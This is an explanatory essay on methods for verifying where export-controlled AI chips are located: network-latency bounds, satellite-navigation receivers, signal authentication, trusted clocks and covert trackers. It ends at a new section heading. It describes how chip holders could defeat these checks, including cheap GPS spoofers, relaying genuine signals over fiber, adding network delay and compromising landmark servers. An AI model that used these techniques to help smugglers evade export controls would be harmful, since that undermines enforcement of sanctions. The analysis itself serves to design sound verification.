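# Ways to locate AI chips other than measuring network latency

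## What must a method for locating AI chips prove?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large artificial-intelligence models. The ones that matter for export policy are data-center accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which operators usually install eight to a server. The United States and several other governments control the export of these chips, chiefly to keep them out of China and a few other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the American controls. BIS can refuse a sale, but it has much less control over what happens to the chips afterwards. Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 that export officials have no accurate and reliable source of information about where a chip ends up running. Their paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),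 a think tank, and much of the later work builds on it. Attempts to provide this missing information are called location verification. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

The gap matters because chips can be diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that their export terms do not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000.

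Nobody has a good count of smuggled AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 100,000 controlled chips were smuggled into China in a single year, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. Trade records reveal far fewer. The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million in Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That sum would buy only a small fraction of the chips in even the lowest estimate.

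The verifier, the party that wants to know where a chip is, may be a government agency, the chipmaker or an independent auditor. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia, for example, will require non-US firms that rent out AI chips to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so that it can confirm the chips' identity and location during BIS inspections. Congress may require some form of location checking through the Chip Security Act, which its leaders have cleared for the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

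### What the verifier may need to know

"Where is the chip?" covers several different claims, and some are far easier to establish than others.

The narrowest claim to prove is that the chip is not in a forbidden country. A verifier who cares only about this doesn't need to know the chip's city or even its country, as long as every place it might be is in a permitted country. An uncertainty of several hundred kilometers is therefore acceptable in Brazil but too large in Gdańsk, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

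A stronger claim is that the chip is in a stated building. To test it, the verifier needs a record of the building where each chip belongs and a method precise enough to distinguish neighboring buildings. Export terms restrict users as well as places, so the building test can catch violations that the country test cannot. For example, the country test would miss a chip moved across town to a barred company's data center, because the chip would still be in a permitted country.

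The verifier may also want to know whether a chip has moved since it was installed. It can check this by comparing new measurements with earlier ones, without placing the chip on a map. If a chip has answered a given server in 12 milliseconds for a year and now takes 40, it may have moved. But as Brass and Aarne concede, the cause may only be a change in the data center's internet connection, so the jump is a reason to investigate, not proof that the chip moved.

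The hardest task is finding a chip with no prior record of where it should be, because the verifier has no stated address to test and must choose among all the places on earth. Such a search could help spot large clusters of chips that someone is assembling to train a model, but Brass and Aarne think this is impractical if the method can only narrow a chip's location to an area more than several kilometers across. They treat this search and the narrower test of whether a chip is outside forbidden countries as separate technical problems, and they recommend adding a solution as soon as possible only for the country test.

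Another proposed use is to notice chips whose reports suddenly stop or make no sense, such as one that gives a position in the middle of the Pacific. This may help show whether the chip's holder is honest, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

### The holder controls the surroundings

Most location technology is designed on the assumption that the person with the device either wants the technology to work or does not know it is there. Someone following a map on a phone does not want to fake their location. An intelligence agency tracing tampered equipment must keep its method secret, but, as Brass and Aarne point out, the method does not have to work against an owner who is actively faking the location. Much of the academic work on locating remote computers grew out of worries that cloud storage providers would cheat by moving customers' data abroad to save money.

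A smuggled AI chip is in the hands of a determined opponent. The holder, meaning whoever physically possesses the chip, controls the building, the power, the network and any antenna on the roof. Every signal the chip receives from outside and every report it sends passes through equipment that the holder can replace.

The holder can use this position to block reports altogether or to spoof the chip's location, which means making a location method report a place where the chip is not. Some spoofing requires forgery. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an industry engineer describes a private data center that impersonates all the Google servers a chip tries to contact, so that the chip measures a delay of 5 milliseconds to a server that is actually far away. He proposes making the servers authenticate themselves. This would expose fake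 servers but would not stop a relay, in which the holder passes genuine messages between the chip and another place so that the chip seems to be there. For example, a small computer in Singapore can forward traffic from a chip in Shanghai, and the signatures remain valid because the messages are unaltered.

How hard will a holder try? Brass and Aarne use three classes, borrowed from an earlier report on chip security:

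- A minimally adversarial holder spends little on cheating and is very anxious not to be caught. Their example is a US technology company.
- A covertly adversarial holder will spend substantial resources but still wants to escape discovery, like an international shell company or a firm with suspicious ties to a hostile government.
- An openly adversarial holder, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, spends very heavily and does not mind if others find out.

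An accurate but insecure method will probably do against the first, because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. An imperfect method can still be useful against the second if cheating leaves traces often enough to be risky. The third calls for a method that the holder cannot defeat, although Brass and Aarne expect even a weaker method to help somewhat, because keeping up a deception takes money and effort.

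Chip smuggling seems to belong mostly to the second class, but a chip may move from one class to another as it changes hands. A distributor in Malaysia could lose its business and perhaps its freedom if it is caught. A data center in China that receives the same chips is beyond the reach of US law, and being caught may do it little harm unless the verifier can act on the chips themselves, for example by disabling or slowing them remotely. A method that deters the distributor may therefore not deter the chips' eventual user.

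### Which chip, and where

Any location method that relies on signals must establish which chip is responding and where the response comes from, and it must link the two.

A method for locating AI chips must prove which chip is being checked, where it is, and that the location evidence belongs to that chip and not to a separate device. This last requirement is called binding. A signature can prove the chip's identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, the chip uses it to sign a message, and the verifier checks the signature. But the signature doesn't show where the chip is. A satellite receiver bolted to a server rack measures only its own position. If the holder unscrews the receiver, leaves it in place and ships the chips elsewhere, it will keep giving the same position, which is still correct for the receiver but not for the chips.

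Binding depends on the key staying in the chip where the manufacturer put it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how binding fails if a chip's holder can read the key and load it onto a second chip in a permitted country. The second chip will then answer all the verifier's challenges, and the verifier will accurately measure its location but attribute it to the first chip.

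A less obvious weakness is that most AI chips cannot run an internet protocol themselves, so the server's main processor (CPU) has to communicate for them. An implementation memo with the same title as Brass and Aarne's paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore requires that the CPU only pass on messages the AI chip has signed and never be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. Otherwise, a server without an AI chip could respond on behalf of a chip on another continent.

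### Sorting and judging the methods

Brass and Aarne sort remote methods into three families according to the source of the evidence.

| Family | How it works | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-reported | The device calculates its own position from outside signals, as a GPS receiver does, and sends it to the verifier | about 3–100 m |
| Topology-based | Someone matches the device to infrastructure at known positions, such as cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses | about 50–500 m for phones in most cities |
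| Delay-based | Servers at known places time messages to and from the device | about 10–1,000 km |

In general, the more precise a family of methods is, the less it can be trusted. Brass and Aarne consider the first two families too easy to manipulate to rely on alone, and they favor the third even though it is less precise. Their scheme does not cover methods that don't use a signal, such as sending an inspector to look for the chip or having a data center's operator sign a statement.

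A method's value to a verifier depends on four properties. The first is resistance to spoofing, whether through forged signals, relays or weak binding. A verifier can measure this resistance by what the chip's holder must spend, know and risk to make the method report a false location.

Hardware cost includes anything the method requires on the chip, in the server or on the roof, and the equipment the verifier must run. A method that needs nothing new on the chip can still require a worldwide network of servers.

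Precision is the size of the area in which the method places the chip. A precision of 3 meters has no value by itself, because a GPS receiver fed a false signal will report a position in the wrong building with the same 3-meter precision. It also matters whether the chip is guaranteed to be inside the area or is only usually there.

The last property is retrofit, which means that the method can be applied to chips that have already left the factory. Chips last for years, and a feature added only to the next generation would not cover those already smuggled.

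### The latency bound as a yardstick

The delay-based family gives the natural standard of comparison because its central claim is a matter of physics. Light in standard optical fiber travels at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose that a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, sends a chip an unpredictable number and the chip signs it and sends it back. The greatest possible distance *D* between them follows from the one-way travel time *T*:

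*D* = *T* × 200 km/ms

In practice, the server measures the round-trip time and halves it. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a one-way time of 5 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This maximum distance is the latency bound. The bound holds even if the signal takes different routes out and back, because it still has to cover at least the distance between the server and the chip twice. The chip's clock doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the server can do all the timing.

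Brass and Aarne work through an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. (It does not quite rule out North Korea, but they think a signal from there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka that fast, given the country's poor connections.) If the company resells the chip to a data center in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, a range that includes most of China as well as Japan. The verifier still doesn't know where the chip is, but it can no longer rule out China, which is enough to begin an investigation.

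The 200 km per millisecond figure assumes the signal travels through fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space run at close to the vacuum speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a holder with such a link could in principle beat the fiber limit, though switching the signal between fiber and radio or laser adds delay. To cover every technology, the verifier can calculate with the vacuum speed, and the 10-millisecond round trip then allows 1,500 km. But the legitimate Tokyo chip's bound also grows, to about 1,400 km from Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai, so the test no longer clears the chip. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays, Brass and Aarne suspect that the stricter calculation would fail to clear legitimate chips quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

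A holder can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Congestion, detours and relays all add time, which widens the circle in which the chip could be. The Singapore computer that forwards traffic from Shanghai therefore cannot hide the time the signal takes to travel between the two cities. A holder can also slow replies on purpose, but this does not help to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country if the verifier follows the rule that O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Under that rule, the verifier assumes a chip is in a restricted location unless its measurements exclude that.

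This security applies only to the bound, not to the finer position estimates that delay measurements can also produce. To produce those estimates, landmarks first ping one another to learn how delay usually relates to distance in their region, then combine readings from many directions. The implementation memo proposes taking the shortest of about 20 pings from each landmark, because temporary congestion can only lengthen a reply. It cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and similar precision with 450 in the United States. Because the estimates assume ordinary network conditions, a chip holder who changes those conditions can shift the estimated location. Gill and colleagues, cited by Brass and Aarne, showed in 2010 that added delay could shift an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

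An unusually fast connection can also mislead a location estimate. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a strand of dark fiber (unused private cable) between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Light in a private cable is still limited to 200 km per millisecond, but the cable avoids the usual detours and queues, so an estimate that allows for those delays will place the chip too close. A holder might also attack the landmarks themselves. In one study that Brass and Aarne describe, controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to shift the result by about 700 km.

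Delay methods can therefore locate a chip to within roughly 10 km when landmark coverage is excellent and the network is cooperative, but their precision can be as coarse as about 1,000 km. In most of the world, even that is enough to show that a chip is outside China. Precision that coarse cannot confirm a street address, and near the border of a restricted country it may not even identify which country the chip is in.

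Cost estimates differ widely. Brass and Aarne put the whole scheme at under $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. They expect to need several dozen landmarks at most, and their "extremely tentative" figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to install each one and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. Fifty such servers running for three years would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allow up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That range matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, so the later figure assumes more servers and a far higher price for each. Renting cloud machines might reduce the cost, since a demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing servers. Even the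 top of the range is small compared with the revenue of a company like Nvidia, and the chip needs no new parts if it already has a secure key and can accept the necessary software.

The latency method's worst limitation is that a chip can answer only when it has power and a network connection, so the method gives no information about a chip in a crate, a warehouse or a switched-off server. Chips are typically diverted while they are offline. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip diverted in transit would escape detection at the time. The verifier's first chance to detect it comes when someone installs the chip and lets it reach a landmark, which the new holder may never do. Ordinary firewalls block the necessary messages unless the holder opens a path for them, and some legitimate data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, a case that O'Gara and colleagues leave as an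 open question. The landmark gets no reply from a spare chip on a shelf, a broken one, one in an isolated laboratory or one in a smuggler's truck, so the verifier cannot tell these cases apart. For this reason, the implementation memo proposes that holders report resales and retirements, which means the verifier must rely on the holder's word for any chip that is offline.

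## Can a satellite-navigation receiver show where a chip is?

GPS, the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS), is the best-known way to locate a device. The European Union runs a similar system, Galileo. A receiver on or near an AI chip could calculate its own position from the satellites' signals and send it to the verifier. The position would be accurate to a few meters, whereas a latency bound is often hundreds of kilometers wide. But the calculation gives the position of the antenna that picked up the signals, and the holder controls where that antenna is and what signals reach it.

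### How a receiver calculates its position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts the time, along with data that lets a receiver work out where the satellite was when it sent the signal. The signal travels at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A receiver with a perfect clock could subtract the sending time from the arrival time and multiply by that speed to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would be enough to find its position. The first places the receiver on a sphere around one satellite. The second gives another sphere, which meets the first in a circle. The third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one of which is normally far out in space, so it can be ruled out.

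Receivers have cheap clocks, however, and a clock that is wrong by 1 millisecond makes every distance wrong by 300 km. The receiver gets around this by treating its clock error as a fourth unknown. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, set out the calculation. The receiver's uncorrected distance to satellite *i*, known as a pseudorange, is

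*Rᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *c* × *δ*

where *dᵢ* is the true distance and *δ* is the clock error. The error is the same for every satellite, so one extra measurement is enough to find it. If the satellite is at (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*) and the receiver at (*x*, *y*, *z*), each satellite supplies one equation:

(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)² = (*Rᵢ* − *c* × *δ*)²

Measurements from four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. With more than four satellites, no position fits all the measurements exactly, because each contains some noise, so the receiver looks for the position that fits them best.

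The precision comes from timing. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so timing a signal to within 10 nanoseconds gives the distance to within 3 meters. The receiver can time signals this finely because each satellite transmits a known code, and the receiver shifts its own copy of that code until it lines up with the incoming signal. Small mistakes in the orbit data, delays in the upper atmosphere and reflections off buildings cause some error, but under an open sky the calculated position is usually accurate to within a few meters.

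### Getting the signal into a server hall

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which is weaker than the background radio noise. A receiver outdoors can still detect them by matching them against known codes. This often fails indoors, and data centers are particularly bad because the chips sit in metal cases, inside metal racks, under a steel or concrete roof. Brass and Aarne think chips in such buildings are unlikely to receive the signals consistently.

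A workable system therefore needs an antenna on the roof and a cable down to the servers. Some data centers already have the antenna because GNSS receivers also supply the exact time, and large databases spread over many machines need synchronized clocks. Google, for example, described in 2012 how its Spanner database relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks in its data centers. It is harder to establish how common these antennas are among other operators. Financial and telecommunications companies also use satellite time, but a small operator can get its time over the internet and may have no antenna.

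A new antenna costs little compared with AI hardware. As a rough estimate, a timing antenna costs at most a few hundred dollars, and the cable, lightning protection and rooftop labor bring the total to between one thousand and several thousand dollars. In a hall with 1,000 servers, a $5,000 installation costs $5 per server. Carrying the signal to every server would cost more, because each rack would need a cable and each server a receiver. An existing timing antenna does not remove this expense, because it normally feeds one or two time servers. These send the time to the other machines over the ordinary network, so those machines never receive the satellite signal.

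The receiver could instead be built into the chip, but it would still need the rooftop signal. Semiconductor Engineering reports that this option takes up valuable chip resources and that customers may find it intrusive. A receiver on the server's circuit board would be easier to fit but also easier to remove.

### How cheaply can someone fake the signal?

Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication and their codes are public, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can produce a signal that a standard receiver accepts.

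In 2011, Tippenhauer and colleagues analyzed what an attacker needs to spoof satellite-navigation receivers, and tested part of the analysis with a commercial signal generator. They found that an attacker can easily make any number of receivers calculate the same false position. Shifting the calculated positions of a group while preserving the distances between them is much harder, because the attacker can then transmit from only a few places. They therefore proposed detecting spoofing by placing several receivers at known distances from each other and checking whether their calculated positions match those distances.

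A verifier could try this defense in a data center by placing a receiver at each corner of the roof, but it assumes that the attacker's signals reach all the receivers at once. Tippenhauer and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the input to each antenna separately can give every receiver whatever position he likes. Out in the open, this requires getting very close to each receiver or using shielding and narrow beams, but the holder of a data center can do it with cables.

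One field test shows roughly what it costs to spoof a satellite-navigation receiver. In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the navigation system of a 213-foot, $80 million yacht about 30 miles off the Italian coast. The owner's side knew about the test. The yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of meters from the intended one, while its chart display showed a straight line and no alarm went off, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). MIT Technology Review's *“Spoofers” Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013) reports that the team built its device for about $2,000.

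Five years later, Zeng, Liu and colleagues built a portable spoofer for $223, about a tenth of the earlier price, from parts that anyone can buy. *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* describes their test of it on a phone in a parking lot in Chengdu, China, after midnight and with permission from the local radio authority. On average, the spoofer took control of the phone's position in about a minute or less. It succeeded every time at distances up to 40 meters, in four out of five attempts at 50 meters and never at 60. In a separate experiment, 38 of 40 people using a driving simulator followed manipulated navigation to the wrong destination without noticing.

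These attackers had a harder task than the holder of an AI chip would have, because they had to overpower a genuine signal that was still reaching the receiver, without alerting the people who relied on it. The holder of a chip can disconnect the real antenna first, and then only has to pass the checks in the verifier's software. A single H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so the equipment would cost a smuggler less than 1% of the price of one chip. The skill required may well be a bigger obstacle than the money, but it is not rare.

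### Authenticated signals

Galileo now offers some protection against forgery. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) became operational on 24 July 2025, and Inside GNSS (2026) calls Galileo the first civilian system to provide cryptographically authenticated navigation data.

With OSNMA, a satellite sends its navigation data together with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver uses the key to check the code, and checks the key itself against public information from the European GNSS Service Centre. A forger can't use the key once it is public, because receivers no longer accept new data under it. The receiver must know the time to within some seconds from another source so that it can tell whether the data arrived before the key became public. But it doesn't have to store any secret, as the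 EU's space agency, EUSPA, explains in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*. This is useful when an opponent holds the receiver, because it contains no secret satellite key to extract.

Suitable receivers are already on sale. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with OSNMA since December 2025. One semiconductor company has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as asset trackers.

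According to the same article, OSNMA does not prevent spoofing. It authenticates the data in the signal, such as the satellite's orbit and clock corrections, but does not directly authenticate the signal's exact arrival time, which the receiver also needs to calculate its position. An attacker might therefore combine genuine data with false timing, although the unpredictable parts of the message make this harder than forging plain GPS.

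A second Galileo service, described in the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, should cover the timing signal too. Galileo encrypts the code on one of its signals and publishes pieces of that code online, locked with OSNMA keys it has not yet released. A receiver downloads the locked pieces and records the encrypted signal. When the satellites broadcast the right key, the receiver unlocks the matching piece and checks it against the recording. Internal tests with some of the satellites began on 3 December 2025, and the program aimed to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites within 2026. The service was not yet available in July 2026.

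GPS is further behind than Galileo on authentication. RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational* (2025) points to a May 2023 white paper that proposed a High Accuracy and Robustness Service for GPS. The foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation systems, reports that the service would need a small budget and cooperation between several departments, but that nobody in government has taken it up. Air Force researchers have designed a scheme called Chimera that would authenticate both the data and the timing code of a civilian GPS signal, but they designed it for trial on an experimental satellite. Galileo may authenticate GPS navigation data before GPS does, through a planned extension of OSNMA.

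The US military already has GPS signals with secret codes, which an attacker cannot generate without the keys. But Tippenhauer and colleagues note that an attacker can still capture the signals and pass them on late without knowing the codes. The United States is also unlikely to install military receivers in commercial data centers abroad, because each receiver would contain secret keys and a suspected smuggler might control the building.

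Satellite Time and Location (STL) is a commercial alternative that uses the Iridium communication satellites, which orbit about 780 km up. These are much closer than GPS satellites, so their signals are far stronger, and STL's suppliers sell it for use indoors. The signal is encrypted, and STL is precise to tens of meters, which is enough to identify a data center. O'Gara and colleagues mention that STL, like OSNMA, might protect better against spoofing. They expect that chip owners would still need to install antennas and that whoever runs the scheme would have to pay for access.

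The strength of the STL signal may be more useful than its encryption. If the signal reached the inside of a server, the antenna could sit a few centimeters from the chip instead of on the roof. Operators would have to measure on site whether enough of the signal gets through a particular building's roof, racks and server cases.

### A genuine signal in the wrong place

Even if the receiver is built into the chip and every signal is authentic, the receiver calculates the position of its antenna, which may be far from the chip. The holder could keep an antenna on a roof in a permitted country and carry its signal to the chip over 2,500 km of fiber. The signatures would remain valid because the signal came from the satellites.

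Light in fiber covers 200 km per millisecond, so the relay delays the signal by 12.5 milliseconds. All the satellites' signals travel through the same fiber, and the delay is therefore the same for each. The pseudoranges become

*Rᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *c* × (*δ* + 12.5 ms)

where *dᵢ* is still the distance from the satellite to the rooftop antenna. At the full speed of light, 12.5 milliseconds corresponds to 3,750 km, so every pseudorange is 3,750 km too long. But the receiver was already solving for an unknown error that is the same for every satellite. It attributes the extra 3,750 km to its clock, concludes that the clock is 12.5 milliseconds further out than it is, and calculates the position of the antenna to within a few meters.

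This happens in ordinary installations too. A GPS receiver in a basement, connected by cable to an antenna on the roof, reports the antenna's position, which is what its owner wants. The position calculation is the same if the cable is longer.

The receiver could detect the relay if it had a trusted clock, one that keeps time independently of the satellites and that the holder cannot reset. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a secure clock near the chip to defend against replayed signals. A more accurate clock would reveal shorter relays. If the clock is accurate to within 1 millisecond, the receiver can detect any fiber relay longer than 200 km, and at 10 microseconds the limit falls to 2 km. Signals travel faster over a microwave or laser link through the air than through fiber, but they would still take more than 8 milliseconds to cover 2,500 km.

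With a trusted clock, a satellite signal would be good evidence of a chip's location. The receiver would calculate the antenna's position, and the clock would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the antenna. This approach has two practical problems.

The first problem is keeping the clock accurate. A quartz clock that is off by one part in a million drifts by 12.5 milliseconds in about three and a half hours, and a server may spend weeks in transit without power. A clock accurate to one part in ten billion would take about four years to drift that far. Small atomic clocks can come close to this accuracy, but they cost thousands of dollars and would need a battery during shipping. Setting the clock over the internet after installation doesn't solve the problem. The chip can get the time from a trusted server, but it can verify that time only to within the message's round trip, which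 the holder can lengthen by delaying the message. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the chip cannot detect a 12.5-millisecond relay. If the round trip is very short, the chip must be close to the server, so the verifier has already located it with a latency bound.

The other problem is that the clock helps only if the holder cannot produce the signal early. The holder can generate a civilian GPS signal in advance and play it at exactly the right moment, so even a perfect clock would not reveal the forgery. With encrypted signals, the holder has to wait for the satellites to transmit, and every kilometer of relay adds delay. OSNMA makes some parts of the signal unpredictable, and Galileo's second authentication service would give a stronger guarantee. The holder can fairly easily get around either a trusted clock or an authenticated signal alone, but the combination would be much harder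 to beat.

### Can the receiver be tied to the chip?

The most natural response to these problems is to make the receiver tamper-resistant and bind it to the chip at the factory. The two would share keys, the receiver would sign its position, and the chip would stop working or report a fault if someone removed the receiver. Pairing parts securely at a factory need not cost much. An Infineon manager told Semiconductor Engineering that his company studied in 2020 what it would take to embed location tracking, with final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms. He estimated that this would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra few dollars would hardly matter on an AI chip, though the increase made no sense for a $2 part.

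Binding of this kind would stop the holder from unscrewing the receiver and leaving it behind, but not from feeding it a false or relayed signal. Tippenhauer and colleagues describe a cargo truck carrying a GPS unit in a tamper-proof case. The unit sends cryptographically authenticated reports to a monitoring center at fixed intervals. Thieves who broadcast false signals near the truck could make the unit report positions unrelated to its real location. They could do this without opening the case or forging a report, because the unit would sign whatever position it calculated.

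The antenna would therefore have to be inside the sealed unit as well. A sealed unit on the roof could receive the satellite signals, but it would not be attached to the chip. A unit inside the server would be attached to the chip, but the building would probably block the signals, so the holder would have to supply them by cable. Honest data centers would need this cable, but a dishonest holder could extend it and move the chip away from the antenna.

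Measuring the length of the cable might solve this problem. A sealed unit on the roof could send the chip an unpredictable number and time the reply. A round trip of 10 microseconds over fiber would place the chip within 1 km of the roof, though the server's network hardware might account for much of that time. The unit would in effect be a landmark server on top of the building, and it would have to survive for years on a roof that the chip's holder controls. The holder could cover the unit with a metal box and transmit a fake satellite signal inside, so the unit would still need an authenticated signal and a trusted clock.

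Receivers can also look for physical signs of spoofing, for instance by using several antennas to check whether the signals come from different parts of the sky. Brass and Aarne consider such receivers promising but not currently feasible for AI chips. The designs aren't widely used, and the extra antennas or gyroscopes probably wouldn't fit on the chip. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about a less direct form of binding, in which his company's systems ping their neighbors to detect when one is removed. This doesn't reveal where the systems are, but it would force a smuggler to move the whole group together, which smugglers who divert complete shipments would do anyway.

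### Checking the raw signal on a server

The verifier can also rely less on the receiver by asking for a recording of the raw satellite signals, instead of a calculated position, and checking the recording on its own server.

In *Location Based Authentication*, Denning and MacDoran (1996) described how computer networks could use GPS signals to check where a user was logging in from. They considered ordinary navigation receivers unsuitable because they are "readily spoofed". They described a commercial product, CyberLocator, in which a sensor with a small antenna turned the raw signals from the visible GPS satellites into a "location signature" and sent it to the host computer. The host could then compare the signature with the signals reaching its own receiver.

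Denning and MacDoran thought that such a signature was almost impossible to forge with the required accuracy. *Dorothy Denning on "geo-encryption"* (McCullagh, 2001), a mailing-list post, quotes a passage in which they gave two reasons. Satellites stray slightly from their predicted orbits in ways that nobody can know in real time, and the US Defense Department was deliberately adding errors to the civilian signal. Trei (1996), in *GPS-based authentication*, wrote to them that members of the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people interested in cryptography, had found the system easy to spoof and also worried that it would leak sensitive location data. Denning and MacDoran's argument became weaker in 2000, when the United States stopped adding the deliberate errors. The orbital deviations remain, but they limit only an attacker who has to predict the signals, because signals recorded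 with the attacker's own antenna already include them.

Sherman Lo and colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2009. GPS satellites broadcast a secret military code on the same frequency as the civilian one, so a recording of the civilian signal also contains the military signal, buried in noise. The user's receiver and a trusted receiver elsewhere each make a short recording, and a server compares the two. If the same military signal appears in both, the user's recording is genuine. The comparison doesn't require the military keys, and a forger cannot imitate the military signal because he doesn't know the code. Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys include this comparison among four anti-spoofing techniques in *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing*, but they warn that any such protection is "a tough sell".

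This method is attractive for locating chips because the verifier does most of the work. The server would give the data center the equivalent of an authenticated civilian GPS signal, and nobody would have to wait for new satellites. The data center would still need a receiver that can record raw samples with enough bandwidth to capture the military signal, and many cheap receivers cannot.

However, a relayed recording also passes this test. The hidden military signal is present in whatever the rooftop antenna picks up, and it remains there after 2,500 km of fiber. The server can determine from the recording which satellites the antenna was receiving and where the antenna stood, but the delay is the only trace of the signal's trip from the antenna to the chip. To use the delay, the verifier must know when the chip made its recording, which again requires a trusted clock in the chip. Without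 one, the verifier can demand a signed recording within a few milliseconds of the broadcast, but this means timing a reply over a network, much like a latency bound.

### Trackers that the holder does not know about

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. The report, carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

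The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS is typically involved, according to the sources, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as airplane parts.

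A hidden tracker can work even without an authenticated signal, a trusted clock or a cryptographic link to any chip, because people don't spoof a device they don't know about. If it has its own battery, it can also report from a truck or a warehouse while the chips are switched off and latency measurements are impossible. It is more likely to receive satellite signals or connect to a mobile network there than in a server hall.

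Hidden trackers are also less useful once smugglers know to search for them. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, from Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful when someone throws the packaging away, and a smuggler who finds a tracker can send it to the declared address so that the chips appear to have arrived. Authorities can accept these risks in an investigation, where a few successful trackers may be enough to build a case. But a legal requirement to report the location of every exported chip could not remain secret, so anyone holding the chips would know what they had to defeat.

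The secrecy is also a problem for the manufacturers. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to place trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it does not put secret tracking devices in its products. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, considered it as likely as not that the companies knew nothing about the trackers. Foreign customers may still wonder whether the companies knew, which gives chipmakers a reason to prefer a method that everyone knows about.

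### Precise, cheap and easy to fool

Satellite positioning is far more precise than a latency bound. It can distinguish adjacent buildings, so even near a border it is clear which country the reported position is in.

A satellite-navigation receiver's greatest weakness is spoofing. Ordinary civilian GPS can be spoofed with equipment costing about $200. Signal authentication prevents forgery, but an attacker can still relay genuine signals from another location. A trusted clock and a sealed connection between antenna and chip could make relays difficult, but no AI chip on the market has them. Without a trusted clock, a relay makes the receiver report a precise but false position, with no sign of error. When location is measured by network latency, a relay only widens the area where the chip could be.

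Hardware cost depends on how much of that protection the verifier wants. A rooftop antenna is cheap and may already be there, while putting a receiver and a trusted clock in every server could add thousands of dollars per machine. That is a small share of the price of a server with eight AI chips, but more than a latency bound costs.

An operator could bolt a receiver to an existing server within minutes, but its reports would be hard to trust because the receiver would not be bound to the chips. The secure version would have to wait for new hardware. A signed satellite position could be a convenient way to confirm an address when the chips' holder has little reason to cheat, as with a large American cloud company. But a shell company in Malaysia could produce the same report from an antenna on its roof after the chips had left for China.

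## What does an IP address reveal about a chip's location?

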